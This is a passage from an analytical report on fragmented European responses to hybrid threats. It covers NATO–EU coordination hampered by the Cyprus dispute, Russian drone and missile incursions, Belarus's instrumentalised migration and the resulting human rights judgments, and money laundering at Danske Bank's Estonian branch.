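The EU can also do much without invoking either clause. It can require governments to identify the companies that run essential services such as power and transport, and require those companies to prepare for sabotage. OSW notes that governments may help pay for this without breaching EU limits on subsidies. The EU also has rules on gas storage and the control of its outer borders. NATO can't legislate on any of this. Both organisations can send teams of experts to a country that asks for them, and EUISS's *Can Europe's new Emergency Security Protocol deliver a credible response* (2026) reports that the EU sent experts to Moldova before its September 2025 election.

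### Türkiye, Cyprus and classified information

A dispute over Cyprus makes it hard for NATO and the EU to plan together. Türkiye invaded the north of the island in 1974, still has troops there and does not recognise the Cypriot government. Türkiye is in NATO and Cyprus is in the EU, but neither is in both. Cyprus joined the EU in 2004 without a security agreement with NATO, and Türkiye has opposed giving it access to NATO's sensitive information ever since. NATO therefore can't share secrets freely with the EU.

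Cyprus uses its own veto in return. Together with Greece, it refuses to let Türkiye join SAFE, the EU's €150 billion defence fund, according to Politis' *Cyprus EU Presidency Sparks Anxiety Over Europe's Defence Agenda*. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) described both countries as using the division of the island as a bargaining chip. Institut du Bosphore (2025) reports that Türkiye reacted sharply even when the EU received unclassified information about NATO's technical standards.

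The political scientist Stephanie Hofmann calls this *hostage-taking*. In her paper *The politics of overlapping organizations*, it is one of three strategies open to governments when two organisations do similar work. A government that belongs to both can also *forum-shop*, taking a problem to whichever organisation suits it better, or *broker* between them. Hostage-taking, she found, led to long delays in sending troops and to wasted resources. But she studied military and police missions abroad, so her findings don't measure how much the dispute slows the response to a drone or an arson attack at home.

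After the Paris attacks of 2015, France invoked Article 42(7) to ask its EU partners for help, although it could have gone to NATO, where it was also a member. This looks like forum-shopping. The EU partners sent more people to missions abroad so that French troops could move elsewhere. *Virtues and Perils of Forum Shopping in European Security* argues that having a choice of venue can help or hinder cooperation, depending on how governments use it, and in the French case it seems to have helped.

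Officials work around the Cyprus problem mostly by cooperating informally. *NATO's Response to Hybrid Threats* (Rühle, 2019) describes how staff on each side wrote "playbooks" for coordinating their responses and began to run parallel exercises. According to the EU and NATO's *Eleventh progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* (2026), staff have also given more than 340 briefings to each other's committees since 2016, or about three a month. The member states' ambassadors meet jointly much less often. The report lists three joint sessions in the year to May 2026. None was about hybrid attacks, and the only formal one concerned the EU's peacekeeping force in Bosnia, which relies on NATO under an agreement older than Cyprus's EU membership.

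Joint declarations by the two organisations' leaders encouraged this informal work. The first, in 2016, made hybrid threats a shared priority and led to a list of 74 common proposals. In 2018 the leaders gave more attention to moving troops across Europe, and in 2023 to infrastructure, space and foreign disinformation. The three declarations are political statements, and none has ended the block on classified information. EDAM, a Turkish think tank, suggested in July 2026 that Türkiye could help end the impasse without recognising Cyprus if the EU opened its defence schemes to Türkiye in return.

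The Hybrid Centre of Excellence in Helsinki, which opened in 2017, avoids the problem by belonging to neither organisation. Finland set it up with support from 32 other countries, and both Türkiye and Cyprus take part. It trains officials, runs exercises and gives NATO and EU staff somewhere to talk, but it cannot order a response to an attack.

### Drones over Poland, Copenhagen and Munich

Two events in autumn 2025 tested these arrangements, with very different results. On the night of 9–10 September, about 20 Russian military drones crossed into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish forces work within NATO's shared air defence network, so radar crews and pilots from several countries were already operating together. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* reports that allied jets shot down four of the drones, the first time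 they had done so.

Poland requested Article 4 consultations the same day. Two days later NATO announced Eastern Sentry, which sent more jets and other existing equipment to its eastern members. The EU has no aircraft to send, but it began planning the European Drone Defence Initiative, a network of radars, jammers and cheaper interceptors. Cost matters because a missile fired from an F-16 costs about $400,000 and the drone it destroys about $35,000.

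On 22 September drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for four hours. This time military radar had not tracked anything crossing a border. ECFR's *Buzzkill* explains that small drones over airports and power stations are largely a civil matter, so local police usually have to identify and stop them. Danish police led the response and the armed forces helped. Shooting at a drone above a busy airport can endanger people below, and few police forces have much practice at it. Several allies lent Denmark anti-drone equipment, and NATO added an air-defence frigate and other assets to Baltic Sentry.

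Drone sightings interrupted flights at Munich airport on two nights in early October. German soldiers could help the police on request, but the law did not allow them to shoot a drone down. That autumn the German cabinet approved bills to let the federal police bring down drones and to let soldiers do so when helping the police. In September, Lithuania's parliament had given the country's army wider powers to shoot down drones.

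The line between police and military responsibility mattered much more in Denmark and Germany than in Poland. A small drone over a runway may belong to a careless hobbyist or to a foreign intelligence service, and the police have to deal with it before they know which. Nobody has publicly proved who was behind most of these flights. The origin of the military drones is usually clear, but governments disagree about whether Russia sent them across the border on purpose.

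New powers did not solve every problem. On 29 May 2026 the Romanian military tracked a Russian drone and sent up two F-16s, but the jets did not fire, for operational reasons and because of "certain legal limitations". The drone hit a block of flats in the city of Galati and injured a boy and his mother. Romania began shooting drones down in July. At Leipzig airport on 5 August, a drone with explosives hit the wing of a parked cargo plane and fell to the ground without detonating, and a bus driver found it. A better agreement between NATO and the EU would not have helped there, because detection failed before any institution could decide whether to act.

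### The missiles of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland, one of them about 35 kilometres from an exercise involving some 2,800 European troops. A Swedish pilot on patrol had NATO's permission to shoot at one, but bad weather kept him from identifying it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (2026). The chain of command had worked for that missile. Poland still asked NATO to speed up decisions on interception, and after the Council met on 23 November, NATO agreed to send a surveillance plane (Prompt Media, *NATO trimite o aeronavă AWACS în Polonia*, 2026).

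Fakti.bg's *NATO discusses Russia's violation of Polish airspace* reports that Poland asked for the meeting, but not under Article 4. Defence24's *Russian missiles in Poland. Allies cautious over NATO Article 4* relays a Reuters report that some European members were avoiding Article 4 requests because they were unsure how far the United States would support them. Article 4 only requires allies to consult, so governments that hesitate to invoke it may be worried that formal talks would expose their disagreements.

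Poland then asked its allies to consider destroying missiles and drones before they arrived. Its foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, argued that shooting them down over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, would count as self-defence. Several ministers were willing to discuss this, according to The Korea Times' *Poland urges NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles, drones before they land* (2026). The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, warned about the war spreading, and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said there was "no consensus". La Nación's *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* notes that NATO needs unanimity to act collectively. If Sikorski is right about self-defence, Poland could lawfully act without that unanimity, but acting alone would be a large risk.

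The EU was meanwhile discussing an Emergency Security Protocol, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had proposed in September. It would let any member state call the others together quickly after a serious threat. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said it should set out how members could respond to attacks below the threshold of NATO's Article 5, whereas Article 4 was "just consultations" (Daily Sabah's *EU security protocol must complement NATO, not duplicate it*). In May, after EU ambassadors had rehearsed their response to an attack, Kallas said the exercise had exposed gaps and the EU still had to settle who does what (European Pravda, 2026). EUISS, the EU's security think tank, believes the EU already has enough tools and needs to get better at combining them. The protocol was still a proposal at the start of December.

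### Whether the division helps Russia

The division wastes some effort. ECFR describes the drone defences on the eastern border as a "hotch-potch" of NATO, EU and national projects, which could duplicate one another and delay a shared picture of what is in the air. The Cyprus dispute makes that picture harder to build, because some of the relevant information is classified and the dispute limits what classified information NATO and the EU can share.

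Having two organisations also has advantages. The EU can freeze a Russian company's assets, which NATO has no power to do, while NATO can put fighter jets over Poland within minutes. If one government blocks action in NATO, the rest may still be able to act through the EU, and EU members outside NATO, such as Ireland and Cyprus, can seek help there. But the EU is a less reliable backup than it looks, because sanctions and Article 5 both need unanimity, and any of the 23 governments that belong to both organisations could block either. Sagan had a similar worry about common-mode errors at nuclear sites, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup.

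There is little evidence that Russia chooses its attacks because of this division. European officials mostly accuse it of testing the threshold of Article 5. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, warned in September 2026 that Russia might stage "accidental" strikes to show that the article was "more theoretical than practical". The Kyiv Independent's *'No longer hybrid'* quotes him and also cites Julian Pawlak, a German security expert, who thinks Russia is testing the space between Europe's current responses and a full military one. A European Parliament report described in Hindustan Times' *Drones, sabotage and a shadow fleet* adds that attackers design their operations to look unconnected, which would help them if defenders each saw only some of the attacks. None of these claims depends on Europe having more than one organisation.

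If Russia were trying to exploit the division of responsibility between NATO and the EU, we might expect it to target mainly countries that belong to only one of them. Poland, Romania, Denmark and Germany belong to both. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because most countries in the region belong to both, and Russia has other reasons to put pressure on Ukraine's neighbours and suppliers.

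The attack whose location best fits the division between NATO and the EU came in March 2026, when a drone hit a British air base on Cyprus while the United States was fighting Iran. Britain is in NATO but not the EU, and Cyprus is in the EU but not NATO. The attacker may not have chosen the base for that reason, since a British base is an obvious target in such a war whichever organisations its host belongs to. The strike made Cyprus, which then held the EU's rotating presidency, more eager to strengthen Article 42(7), the EU's mutual defence clause. In April, EU leaders asked for a plan setting out how the clause would work.

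## Migrants used as pressure on the borders of Poland, Lithuania and Finland

In 2021, thousands of people began crossing from Belarus into the European Union. The border guards of Poland, Lithuania and Latvia were clearly responsible for responding and had full powers on their own side of the border, but conflicting duties made the response hard. Guards are supposed to stop people crossing illegally, particularly when a hostile government is sending them. But some of those people may be refugees, and European human rights law forbids states from sending anyone back to torture or inhuman treatment.

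### How Belarus did it

In August 2020 Alexander Lukashenko claimed a sixth term as president of Belarus in an election that many governments dismissed as a sham. The EU imposed sanctions after his security services crushed the protests that followed, and added more when Belarus forced a Ryanair flight to land in Minsk in May 2021 and arrested a journalist on board. Lukashenko told parliament that month that Belarus had been stopping migrants and drugs, and that Europeans would now have to "catch them and eat them yourself". Belarusian officials had made similar threats in 2002, according to *Instrumentalized migration and the Belarus crisis* (Sari, 2023), a legal study for the Hybrid Centre of Excellence.

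Belarus then issued tourist visas to people who would never otherwise have gone there, according to taz's *Urteil zu Pushbacks*. Most came from Iraq and Afghanistan, and many were children. The EU's home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, said a Belarusian state tourist company organised the trips and travellers paid deposits of thousands of dollars. The travellers stayed in approved hotels before men in unmarked uniforms drove them to the border in unmarked vans. Belarusian guards helped people to cross, threatened some who hesitated, and stopped others from leaving the border area.

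In August 2021 a group of 32 Afghans became stuck near the Polish village of Usnarz Górny. Polish forces wouldn't let them in to claim asylum and Belarusian forces wouldn't let them turn back, as Interia's *Europejski Trybunał orzekł w sprawie Polski. Szef BBN zabrał głos, "budzi pytania* recounts. They lived in a makeshift camp until late October.

Poland recorded about 3,500 attempted crossings in August 2021, 7,700 in September and 17,300 in October. Lithuania detained 4,150 irregular migrants from Belarus between January 2021 and January 2022, compared with 81 in the previous year. It blocked a further 8,245 entries in the second half of that period. Sari points out that these numbers were far lower than those on other routes into Europe in earlier years.

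### Russia and the Finnish border

Finland faced similar pressure on a smaller scale in 2023, a few months after it joined NATO. Russian border guards had for years turned back travellers who lacked papers to enter Finland. Finnish officials said the guards began to let them through that autumn. About 1,300 people, from countries such as Syria, Somalia and Yemen, asked for asylum at the eastern border, most of them in November. Some arrived on bicycles because the crossings did not admit pedestrians.

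Finland closed its road crossings with Russia in stages and had shut all of them by the end of November. It briefly reopened two in December but closed them again when more asylum seekers arrived. People could still claim asylum at Finnish airports and harbours, but this did not help those waiting on the Russian side of the closed crossings. Russia denied sending the asylum seekers. The evidence against Russia is weaker than that against Belarus because it rests mainly on the change in how Russian guards behaved.

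### Why the law put the defenders in a bind

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. Judges have long read it as also barring a state from sending someone to a country where they face a real risk of such treatment, a rule called *non-refoulement*. A government can suspend some Convention rights in a war or other emergency, but not this one. The rule also protects people individually, so a government can't satisfy it by deciding that most of a group are not refugees.

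The three governments knew that the rule covered Belarus. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights had found that Poland broke Article 3 by returning asylum seekers to Belarus. ELENA Forum describes a later judgment that applied the same reasoning to a Chechen family whom Polish guards had repeatedly turned away.

According to Sari, a state that uses migrants for pressure can harm its neighbour in two ways. It can send more people than the neighbour can house and process, and it can set the neighbour's citizens and allies arguing with each other. A government that lets everyone in mostly takes on the practical burden and angers some voters. If it shuts everyone out, it avoids that burden but faces lawsuits, criticism abroad and the sight of families freezing at its fence. Either response may also encourage the hostile state to try again.

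The law also bound the two sides unequally. Belarus was not a party to the Convention, so nobody could take it to the court in Strasbourg. Its reputation was already so bad that further criticism did it little harm, and it had no free press or effective opposition at home. Sari cites a November 2021 statement by more than 100 European organisations, which condemned Belarus in one line and criticised the EU and its members in the rest. He thinks the criticisms may have had merit but held only one side to account.

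Sari concludes that Belarus deliberately targeted its neighbours' legal commitments, which seems likely, though he infers it from conduct and public statements. The evidence of deliberate action is much better here than for the Baltic cables, since Lukashenko announced a change of policy and state bodies carried it out. But a government that controls a migration route, and knows how much European voters argue about migration, has reason to use it whatever asylum law says. Belarus also stopped migrants from turning back, which left Poland with people at its fence whom it could neither lawfully ignore nor easily send home. This is more direct evidence that Belarus was targeting the legal commitments, though it may simply not have wanted the migrants back in Minsk.

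### Pushbacks, barriers and new laws

All three governments relied mainly on *pushbacks*, in which guards return people across the border without examining asylum claims. They also considered asking for consultations under NATO's Article 4. In mid-2022, Poland finished a steel barrier 5.5 metres high along 186 kilometres of the border, at a cost of about €350 million. Its border guard recorded almost 40,000 attempted crossings in 2021 and about 16,000 in 2022, but the figure rose to about 30,000 in 2024.

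Those figures count attempts, and pushbacks inflate them. Lithuanian guards returned the same four Cubans six times in ten days in 2022, so those four people could have added twenty-four attempts to the count. The figures may reflect how often guards sent people back as much as how many people Belarus was sending.

Pressure on countries further up the route seems to have helped more quickly. After lobbying by the EU, Iraq stopped flights to Minsk, and in November 2021 Türkiye barred Iraqi, Syrian and Yemeni citizens from boarding flights there. Attempts to enter Poland fell over the following months, although winter had also begun. The restrictions avoided the conflict at the fence, but they kept people who needed protection from travelling.

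Finland passed a border law in July 2024 by 167 votes to 31. The government needed a five-sixths majority because the law departed from the constitution. The law lets the government stop taking asylum claims along part of the border, for up to a month at a time, when another state is using migrants to put pressure on Finland. Guards must still admit children, disabled people and other especially vulnerable people, and anyone who would face a real risk of torture or similar treatment if returned. Parliament extended the law in 2025, although Finland had not yet used it.

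Poland suspended the right to claim asylum at its border with Belarus in March 2025, with exceptions for groups such as unaccompanied children and pregnant women. The suspension lasts 60 days at a time. *Polish Opposition Leader*, a report based on agency copy in the partisan Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News, says the government renewed it in November 2026 despite a sharp fall in attempted crossings.

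The EU's response, Regulation 2024/1359, is milder. It covers several kinds of migration crisis, including deliberate pressure by another state. A government facing one may take longer to register claims and may process nearly all new arrivals at the border, in conditions that taz compares to detention, but it still has to examine the claims. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in June 2022 that even a declared emergency did not allow Lithuania to shut irregular migrants out of the asylum procedure.

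### The judgments of 24 November 2026

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, decided cases against Poland, Latvia and Lithuania on the same day. It sat as a Grand Chamber of 17 judges, whose judgments are final. The court had dealt with sudden mass arrivals before, but considered these cases different because Belarus had organised the crossings for political ends.

The judges defined the *instrumentalisation* of migration as a state encouraging, facilitating or forcing the movement of foreigners to another country's border in order to destabilise that country or its region. The movement must also be liable to endanger the target country's essential functions, including keeping law and order, protecting national security and meeting its obligations under the Convention.

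In such a situation, returning someone to the state that sent them does not in itself violate Article 3. The authorities no longer have to ask whether that state would give the person a proper asylum hearing. The European Court of Human Rights' *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026), a press release on the judgments, lists two groups whom guards must still detect before sending anyone back:

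- people with evident vulnerabilities, for example because of age, ill health or disability;
- people with a specific basis for claiming that return would evidently expose them to a real and immediate threat to life, or to a real and immediate risk of ill-treatment serious enough to breach Article 3.

People in the latter group have to provide whatever evidence can reasonably be expected of them. General reports about conditions in Belarus can support a claim but can't establish one on their own. The judges said they would consider valid reasons for missing evidence.

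**Poland.** Only two of the 32 Afghans from Usnarz Górny had continued with the case. Warszawa w Pigułce's *Polska naruszyła konwencję migracyjną. Izba Europejskiego Trybunału Praw Człowieka zdecydowała* reports that the judges considered the camp, on the Belarusian side, to be outside Poland's jurisdiction. But one of the two men crossed the border on 20 October 2021, and Poland sent him back despite the Strasbourg court's interim order not to. The judges held unanimously that this violated Article 3. His account of conditions in the camp alone would not have been enough to protect him, but the order meant that Poland should have recognised that he was at particular risk. Poland had also violated both men's right to bring their case by keeping their lawyers away from them.

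**Latvia.** The applicants were Iraqi Kurds. The judges found unanimously that Latvia had violated Article 3 by sending back five young children together with the parents and adult sibling they depended on, but not by returning the other adults. They also found that Latvia had kept people in degrading conditions near the border, where, according to ABC Color's *TEDH* (2026), they lacked adequate shelter from cold and rain and had little access to food or medical care. Latvia had also detained children for months without proper safeguards. It must pay €112,500, according to Jauns.lv's *Латвию обязали выплатить 112 500 евро за возвращение курдских детей в Беларусь*. Doughty Street Chambers, a group of London barristers, had described allegations of beatings and the use of tasers, which Latvia disputed, and the judges found no violation over the alleged violence.

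**Lithuania.** The four Cubans said they had asked for asylum each time guards caught them. According to Strasbourg Observers, they first reached the border by choice. After Lithuania sent them back at gunpoint, Belarusian officials forced them to cross again. The judges did not decide whether the Cubans had asked for asylum, because a request alone would not have shown the specific risk that the new test requires. They held by eleven votes to six that the returns had not violated Article 3. But Lithuania had unlawfully detained the four for about six months, automatically and without individual decisions. It owes each €15,000, according to Kurier Wileński's *Litwa mówi o historycznym osiągnięciu. Jest wyrok EPTC ws. kryzysu* (2026). Lithuania had given them refugee status and permanent residence in 2023.

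### Whether the right is still absolute

A commentary on the European Law Blog argues that the judges in effect suspended Article 3, which no state is allowed to suspend. The article still forbids the same treatment, but states now have to notice only the obvious cases of risk instead of assessing each person's. A government that formally suspends a right has to notify the Council of Europe and show that the measure is strictly necessary, and neither requirement applied here. The commentary also calls the definition circular, since a state's difficulty in meeting its Convention obligations becomes a reason to require less of it. The judgments don't explain who decides when instrumentalisation has begun or ended.

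The new test is hard to pass in a forest at night. A child is easy to recognise, but a survivor of torture or a victim of trafficking may not be, and many people at a border have no interpreter or lawyer to help them explain their situation. *On Instrumentalizing Migration* (Heri, 2026) criticises the use of vulnerability to decide who gets an individual assessment at all. The outcome can also depend on luck. The Afghan man won because of an interim order. The Cubans had one too, but border officers did not hear of it immediately, and the judges accepted Lithuania's explanation.

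A migrant's protection now also depends on what a third country does. Suppose two Cubans with the same history enter the EU, one from Serbia and the other from Belarus. Before returning the first man to Serbia without examining his claim, a government must check whether he could get a proper asylum hearing there. It can skip that check for the second because Lukashenko's government brought him to the border for its own purposes. The six dissenting judges objected that their task was to assess Lithuania's conduct, not Belarus's. Before the hearing, Amnesty International's *Europe* (2025) had argued that Belarus's mistreatment of migrants called for "more rather than less humanity".

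The three governments told the judges that they had faced an emergency. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Urteil zu Menschenrechten*, they also said the applicants had legal ways to enter and did not use them, which the applicants denied. After the judgments, Lithuania's justice minister, Rita Tamašunienė, said the Court had recognised "a deliberate attack" by Belarus and the right of states to respond. The president of Latvia's Constitutional Court, Irēna Kucina, told the news agency LETA that the ruling was realistic. The head of Poland's National Security Bureau, Bartosz Grodecki, was less satisfied and questioned whether European human rights law takes enough account of hybrid attacks.

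The governments' best argument is that Belarus was never going to offer these people a fair asylum hearing, so a rule that made return depend on one would have let Lukashenko decide how many people his neighbours had to admit. The judges evidently shared this worry, and described Belarus's conduct as an attempt to exploit the Convention against its purpose. But the lack of a fair hearing in Belarus also makes return more dangerous for a refugee. The Cuban case shows how much the new test can miss. Lithuania returned the Cubans six times without having to find out whether Belarus would send them to Cuba. Their refugee status concerned the danger in Cuba and doesn't prove that Belarus would have sent them there. A short individual interview, with an interpreter, would have left Lithuania free to refuse people with no claim, but it would also have taken time and staff, which Belarus was trying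 to exhaust.

### Calling it an attack

In August 2021 the prime ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states called Belarus's actions a "hybrid attack", and EU leaders adopted the phrase that October. The phrase has no settled meaning in international law. Under the UN Charter, a state may defend itself by force against an *armed attack*, but calling something a hybrid attack does not create that right or suspend anyone's claim to asylum.

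Critics also worry about how the word "weaponisation" portrays the people at the border. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, Michael O'Flaherty, told the judges in his *Oral intervention before the Grand Chamber in the case of H.M.M* that talk of hybrid threats and "weaponisation" gives the impression that people who cross irregularly are equivalent to the government exploiting them. Sari agrees that the language of war is unhelpful and prefers "instrumentalised migration". But he thinks that treating the events as ordinary migration would misrepresent them by leaving out what Belarus did. The judges used his preferred term and added that treating people as instruments is an affront to the Convention's values.

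### Who paid

More than a dozen people had died near the borders by late 2021, including a one-year-old Syrian child who died in the forest. The Polish group We Are Monitoring had counted more than 80 deaths in the border area by the end of 2024. Belarus brought people there and kept them from leaving, but pushbacks also returned some of them to the forest in winter.

The border pressure has also harmed guards, soldiers and residents. On 24 October 2021, about 60 people with sticks and stones tried to force their way into Poland near Usnarz Górny and injured several border guards. In 2024, a migrant stabbed a Polish soldier through the barrier, and he later died. In Finland, the closed crossings have cut off Russian-speaking residents from relatives a short drive away.

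If Al-Ahed News is right that Poland owes the two Afghans €25,000 in total, the three governments must pay the applicants just under €200,000 between them, far less than the more than €200 million Lithuania is seeking from Belarus at the International Court of Justice. Sari, writing before Lithuania brought that case, doubted that legal action could penalise a government quickly or severely enough to deter it from using migrants in this way.

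## Danske Bank's Estonian branch and supervision split between two countries

Between 2007 and 2015, foreign customers moved roughly €200 billion through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. The figure comes from the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), which the bank commissioned from the Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle. Many of the payments looked like money laundering, in which people disguise the proceeds of crime. Nobody saw them as clearly as guards at the Polish border saw the people at the fence, because the view was split among banks, company registries and supervisors in several countries, each of which held part of the evidence.

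### Branch, subsidiary and supervisor

A bank can operate abroad through a *subsidiary* or a *branch*. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own licence and capital, and the country where it is based supervises it. A branch is part of the parent bank and relies on the parent's licence and capital. Under EU rules, the *home supervisor*, in the parent's country, checks that the whole bank is solvent and well run, while the *host supervisor*, in the branch's country, checks that the branch follows local rules against money laundering.

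Danske bought the Estonian business in 2007 as a subsidiary and turned it into a branch in 2008. Danish inspectors visited in 2009 and 2011 to examine its loans, according to the Danish FSA (2019), Denmark's financial supervisor. The branch's foreign customers borrowed very little and used it mainly to move money, so an inspector looking for bad loans had little reason to notice them.

Danske's headquarters in Copenhagen couldn't see much of what the branch was doing either. It had planned to move the branch onto the group's computer system, but dropped the plan in August 2008 because it decided the move would cost too much. Many of the branch's customer files were in Estonian or Russian.

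### Following one payment

Suppose a Russian businessman wants to hide $1 million he made by evading tax. He pays it to company A, which has an account in Moldova. A sends the money to B, a British partnership that has an account at the Estonian branch but no real business. B forwards it the same day to company C in Turkey. Because the payment is in dollars, it passes through a *correspondent bank*, which handles dollar payments for banks that can't make them directly.

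| Institution | What it could see | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| British company registry | B's address and published accounts | B's bank payments |
| Estonian branch | B's file, the payment from A and the payment to C | The businessman, and anyone C pays |
| Correspondent bank | Dollar payments by many of the branch's customers | The branch's files on those customers |
| Danske's headquarters | The branch's profits and its reports on its own controls | Individual customers and payments |
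| Estonian financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports of suspicious activity | Whatever the branch reports, and what other authorities know | Customers whom nobody reports |
| Estonian supervisor | The branch's procedures and a sample of its files | Most payments, and what Copenhagen knew |
| Danish supervisor | The whole bank's capital, loans and management | The branch's customers |

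Some of the evidence only had to be put together. Bruun & Hjejle found about 1,700 customers whose published revenue differed greatly from the amounts passing through their accounts. About 3,500 others shared addresses or other details that marked them as suspicious. The customers included 53 Danish limited partnerships registered at seven addresses in Copenhagen, Danske's home city.

This resembles the linkage blindness of police forces that don't compare their murder cases. But the branch could have made many of these connections itself, and the law required it to know who its customers were and monitor their payments. It generally didn't screen incoming payments automatically. The split view made the branch's failure harder for others to spot, but didn't cause it.

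### What the bank's inquiry found

About 10,000 customers belonged to the branch's "non-resident portfolio" at some point between 2007 and 2015. Investigators added about 5,000 others with foreign connections to their review. By September 2018 they had examined about 6,200 customers and judged nearly all suspicious. They started with the customers who showed the most warning signs, so the same proportion may not hold for the rest.

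Bruun & Hjejle did not estimate how much of the €200 billion was suspicious, but expected it to be a large part. It also did not conclude that anyone had laundered money, because that requires proof that the money came from a crime, which a bank rarely has. The firm advised Danske on other matters and did not present its inquiry as fully independent. Its account of the branch's controls is still damning, and the Danish supervisor had already reached similar conclusions about the bank's management.

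In 2013 the foreign customers brought in 99% of the branch's profit before credit losses. But the branch held only about 0.5% of the group's assets, which made it easy to overlook from Copenhagen.

### The warnings

In June 2007 the Russian central bank wrote to the Danish supervisor about suspicious transactions by the Estonian bank's customers, which it put at "billions of rubles monthly". The Danish supervisor asked Danske for an explanation. Danske replied in August that a recent Estonian inspection had produced no "material observations". The inspectors had criticised how the bank checked its foreign customers, and Estonia ordered improvements in September. The Danish supervisor received the Estonian conclusions around the same time, so it could have noticed that Danske's answer was wrong.

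A follow-up inspection in 2009 was much more favourable. In 2010, Danske's executives learned that the branch filed 30% of all suspicious activity reports from Estonian banks. One explanation they heard was that Danske had higher standards than its competitors.

In 2012, Estonia's supervisor raised the branch's large number of foreign customers with its Danish counterpart. The Danish supervisor asked Danske about them, found the answer too vague and asked again. It then provisionally accepted a detailed description of the branch's controls. In 2013, the Russian central bank sent Estonia a list of suspicious customers, and the Danish supervisor asked Danske about this too. Danske replied within a day that nothing had changed.

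The Estonian supervisor met the branch's management that April. The branch wrote the minutes, which said that its internal rules met the legal requirements. Estonian officials added that the branch seemed to take more risk than other Estonian banks. Danske then sent the minutes to the Danish supervisor, which therefore received Estonia's opinion partly in the branch's own words. But the Estonians also told the Danes directly that they had checked the Russian customers on the list and found no significant breaches, so the false reassurance came from the Estonian supervisor as well as the bank.

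That summer a correspondent bank stopped handling the branch's dollar payments because of concerns about money laundering. Another correspondent seems to have agreed to take them on. In December 2013 the head of the branch's markets department sent headquarters a whistleblowing report about a customer that had filed false accounts with the British registry. Danske's auditors went to Estonia in February 2014. An employee told them that the branch did not identify its customers' real owners because doing so could cause the customers problems if the Russian authorities asked for information.

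Danske stopped some of the business but never properly investigated the whistleblower's allegations. It first told the Danish supervisor in January 2015 that its earlier assurances had been wrong. By then Estonian inspectors had visited the branch and reported in their September 2014 draft that it "systematically" took on customers with "the simplest and most common suspicious circumstances". The branch fully accepted only one of their observations and rejected 28.

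Estonia issued formal orders in July 2015. The same month, the correspondent bank that cleared most of the branch's dollars also raised concerns. It later reviewed ten of the branch's important dollar customers and was comfortable with only one. Bruun & Hjejle say that Danske began to close the portfolio properly only after both interventions, and that it had almost finished by the end of the year. Their effects are hard to separate, but the correspondent bank had an advantage because it could refuse to handle Danske's dollar payments, whereas Danske could argue with a supervisor's findings for months.

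### What the supervisors said in their defence

The Danish FSA argues that Estonia was responsible for supervising the branch on money laundering and that it followed up every inquiry it received. It also says that Danske gave it inaccurate information and that branch employees hid violations from both Copenhagen and the Estonian supervisor. In May 2018 the two supervisors issued a joint statement describing the same division of duties.

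Estonia later disputed how far back that division went. ERR News' *Estonian financial supervision authority rejects blame in Danske case* reports Estonia's argument that the duties were properly allocated only by the EU's fourth anti-money-laundering directive, which took effect in 2015. The joint statement cites that directive, so it doesn't establish who was responsible in 2007. The Danes reasonably reply that Estonia had in practice carried out the money-laundering inspections since 2007.

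Both supervisors could probably have acted sooner. In 2013 the Danes suggested inspecting the branch and repeatedly invited the Estonians to take part. The next year the Estonians carried out their own inspections without the Danes. Estonia's supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, has since pointed out that EU law allowed the Danes to inspect the branch after simply giving notice. The supervisors' responsibilities seem to have overlapped here, with each waiting for the other while the payments continued.

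The Estonian record is also less consistent than it later appeared. Finantsinspektsioon's *The internal report of Danske is clear evidence* (2018) presents the bank's inquiry as confirming what Estonian inspectors had found since 2007. *Exceptional release of cross border payments made by banks in Estonia*, from Eesti Pank, the Estonian central bank, says that Estonia informed Denmark of its findings in five years. According to the Danish account, however, the Estonians reported no serious problems in two of those years, 2009 and 2013.

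In February 2019 Estonia ordered the branch to close, and its supervisor's chairman complained that Denmark had "handled the bank softly". Hours earlier, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, had opened an inquiry into the case, according to MoneyAge's *Danske Bank commanded to close Estonia branch*. The EBA dropped the inquiry in April after its board voted down a draft finding that the supervisors had breached EU law. The board's voting members were the heads of national supervisors. They had an interest in avoiding a precedent that could later count against them, although they may also have thought the rules had been too unclear to support a finding.

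American prosecutors got further, and in December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in New York to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. It admitted misleading American banks about its Estonian customers and controls so that it could keep making dollar payments. Sending money through New York had spread the evidence to another country, but it also gave the United States the power to prosecute.

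### Why customers chose the branch

The foreign business began before the split in supervision. One of the branch's Estonian predecessors built a Russian clientele after the collapse of the Soviet Union and opened a Moscow office in 1997. When Danske took over, about a third of the 10,000 customers already had accounts. The portfolio had roughly 3,500 customers at the end of 2007, just before the subsidiary became a branch, and 3,900 five years later. Eesti Pank found that payments grew strongly until 2014, but many things besides the change in supervisor could explain that growth.

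Location mattered, because Estonia had close economic ties with Russia and its banks were used to Russian customers. But Latvian banks held most of foreigners' deposits in the Baltic states. Danske's portfolio made up only 9% of those deposits at the end of 2013, so a division of duties between Denmark and Estonia can't explain the region's appeal.

Price is a less convincing explanation. Some customers wanted a cheaper service, and in 2013 the branch described one bond-trading scheme as a faster, cheaper and more reliable way to get money out of Russia than an ordinary bank transfer. But staff in Copenhagen worried that other customers hardly seemed to care what they paid. In 2012 a Danske executive wrote on a memo about the branch, "What is the motivation for these customers opening an account with Sampo?", using the branch's old name.

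Lax or corrupt staff explain the branch's appeal to these customers better than split supervision does. A customer who knew that the branch would not ask for the real owner's name did not need to know which country supervised it. Bruun & Hjejle identified 42 employees and agents involved in suspicious activity, though not all of it necessarily concerned the foreign customers. Danske reported eight former employees to the police, and Estonia arrested ten in December 2018.

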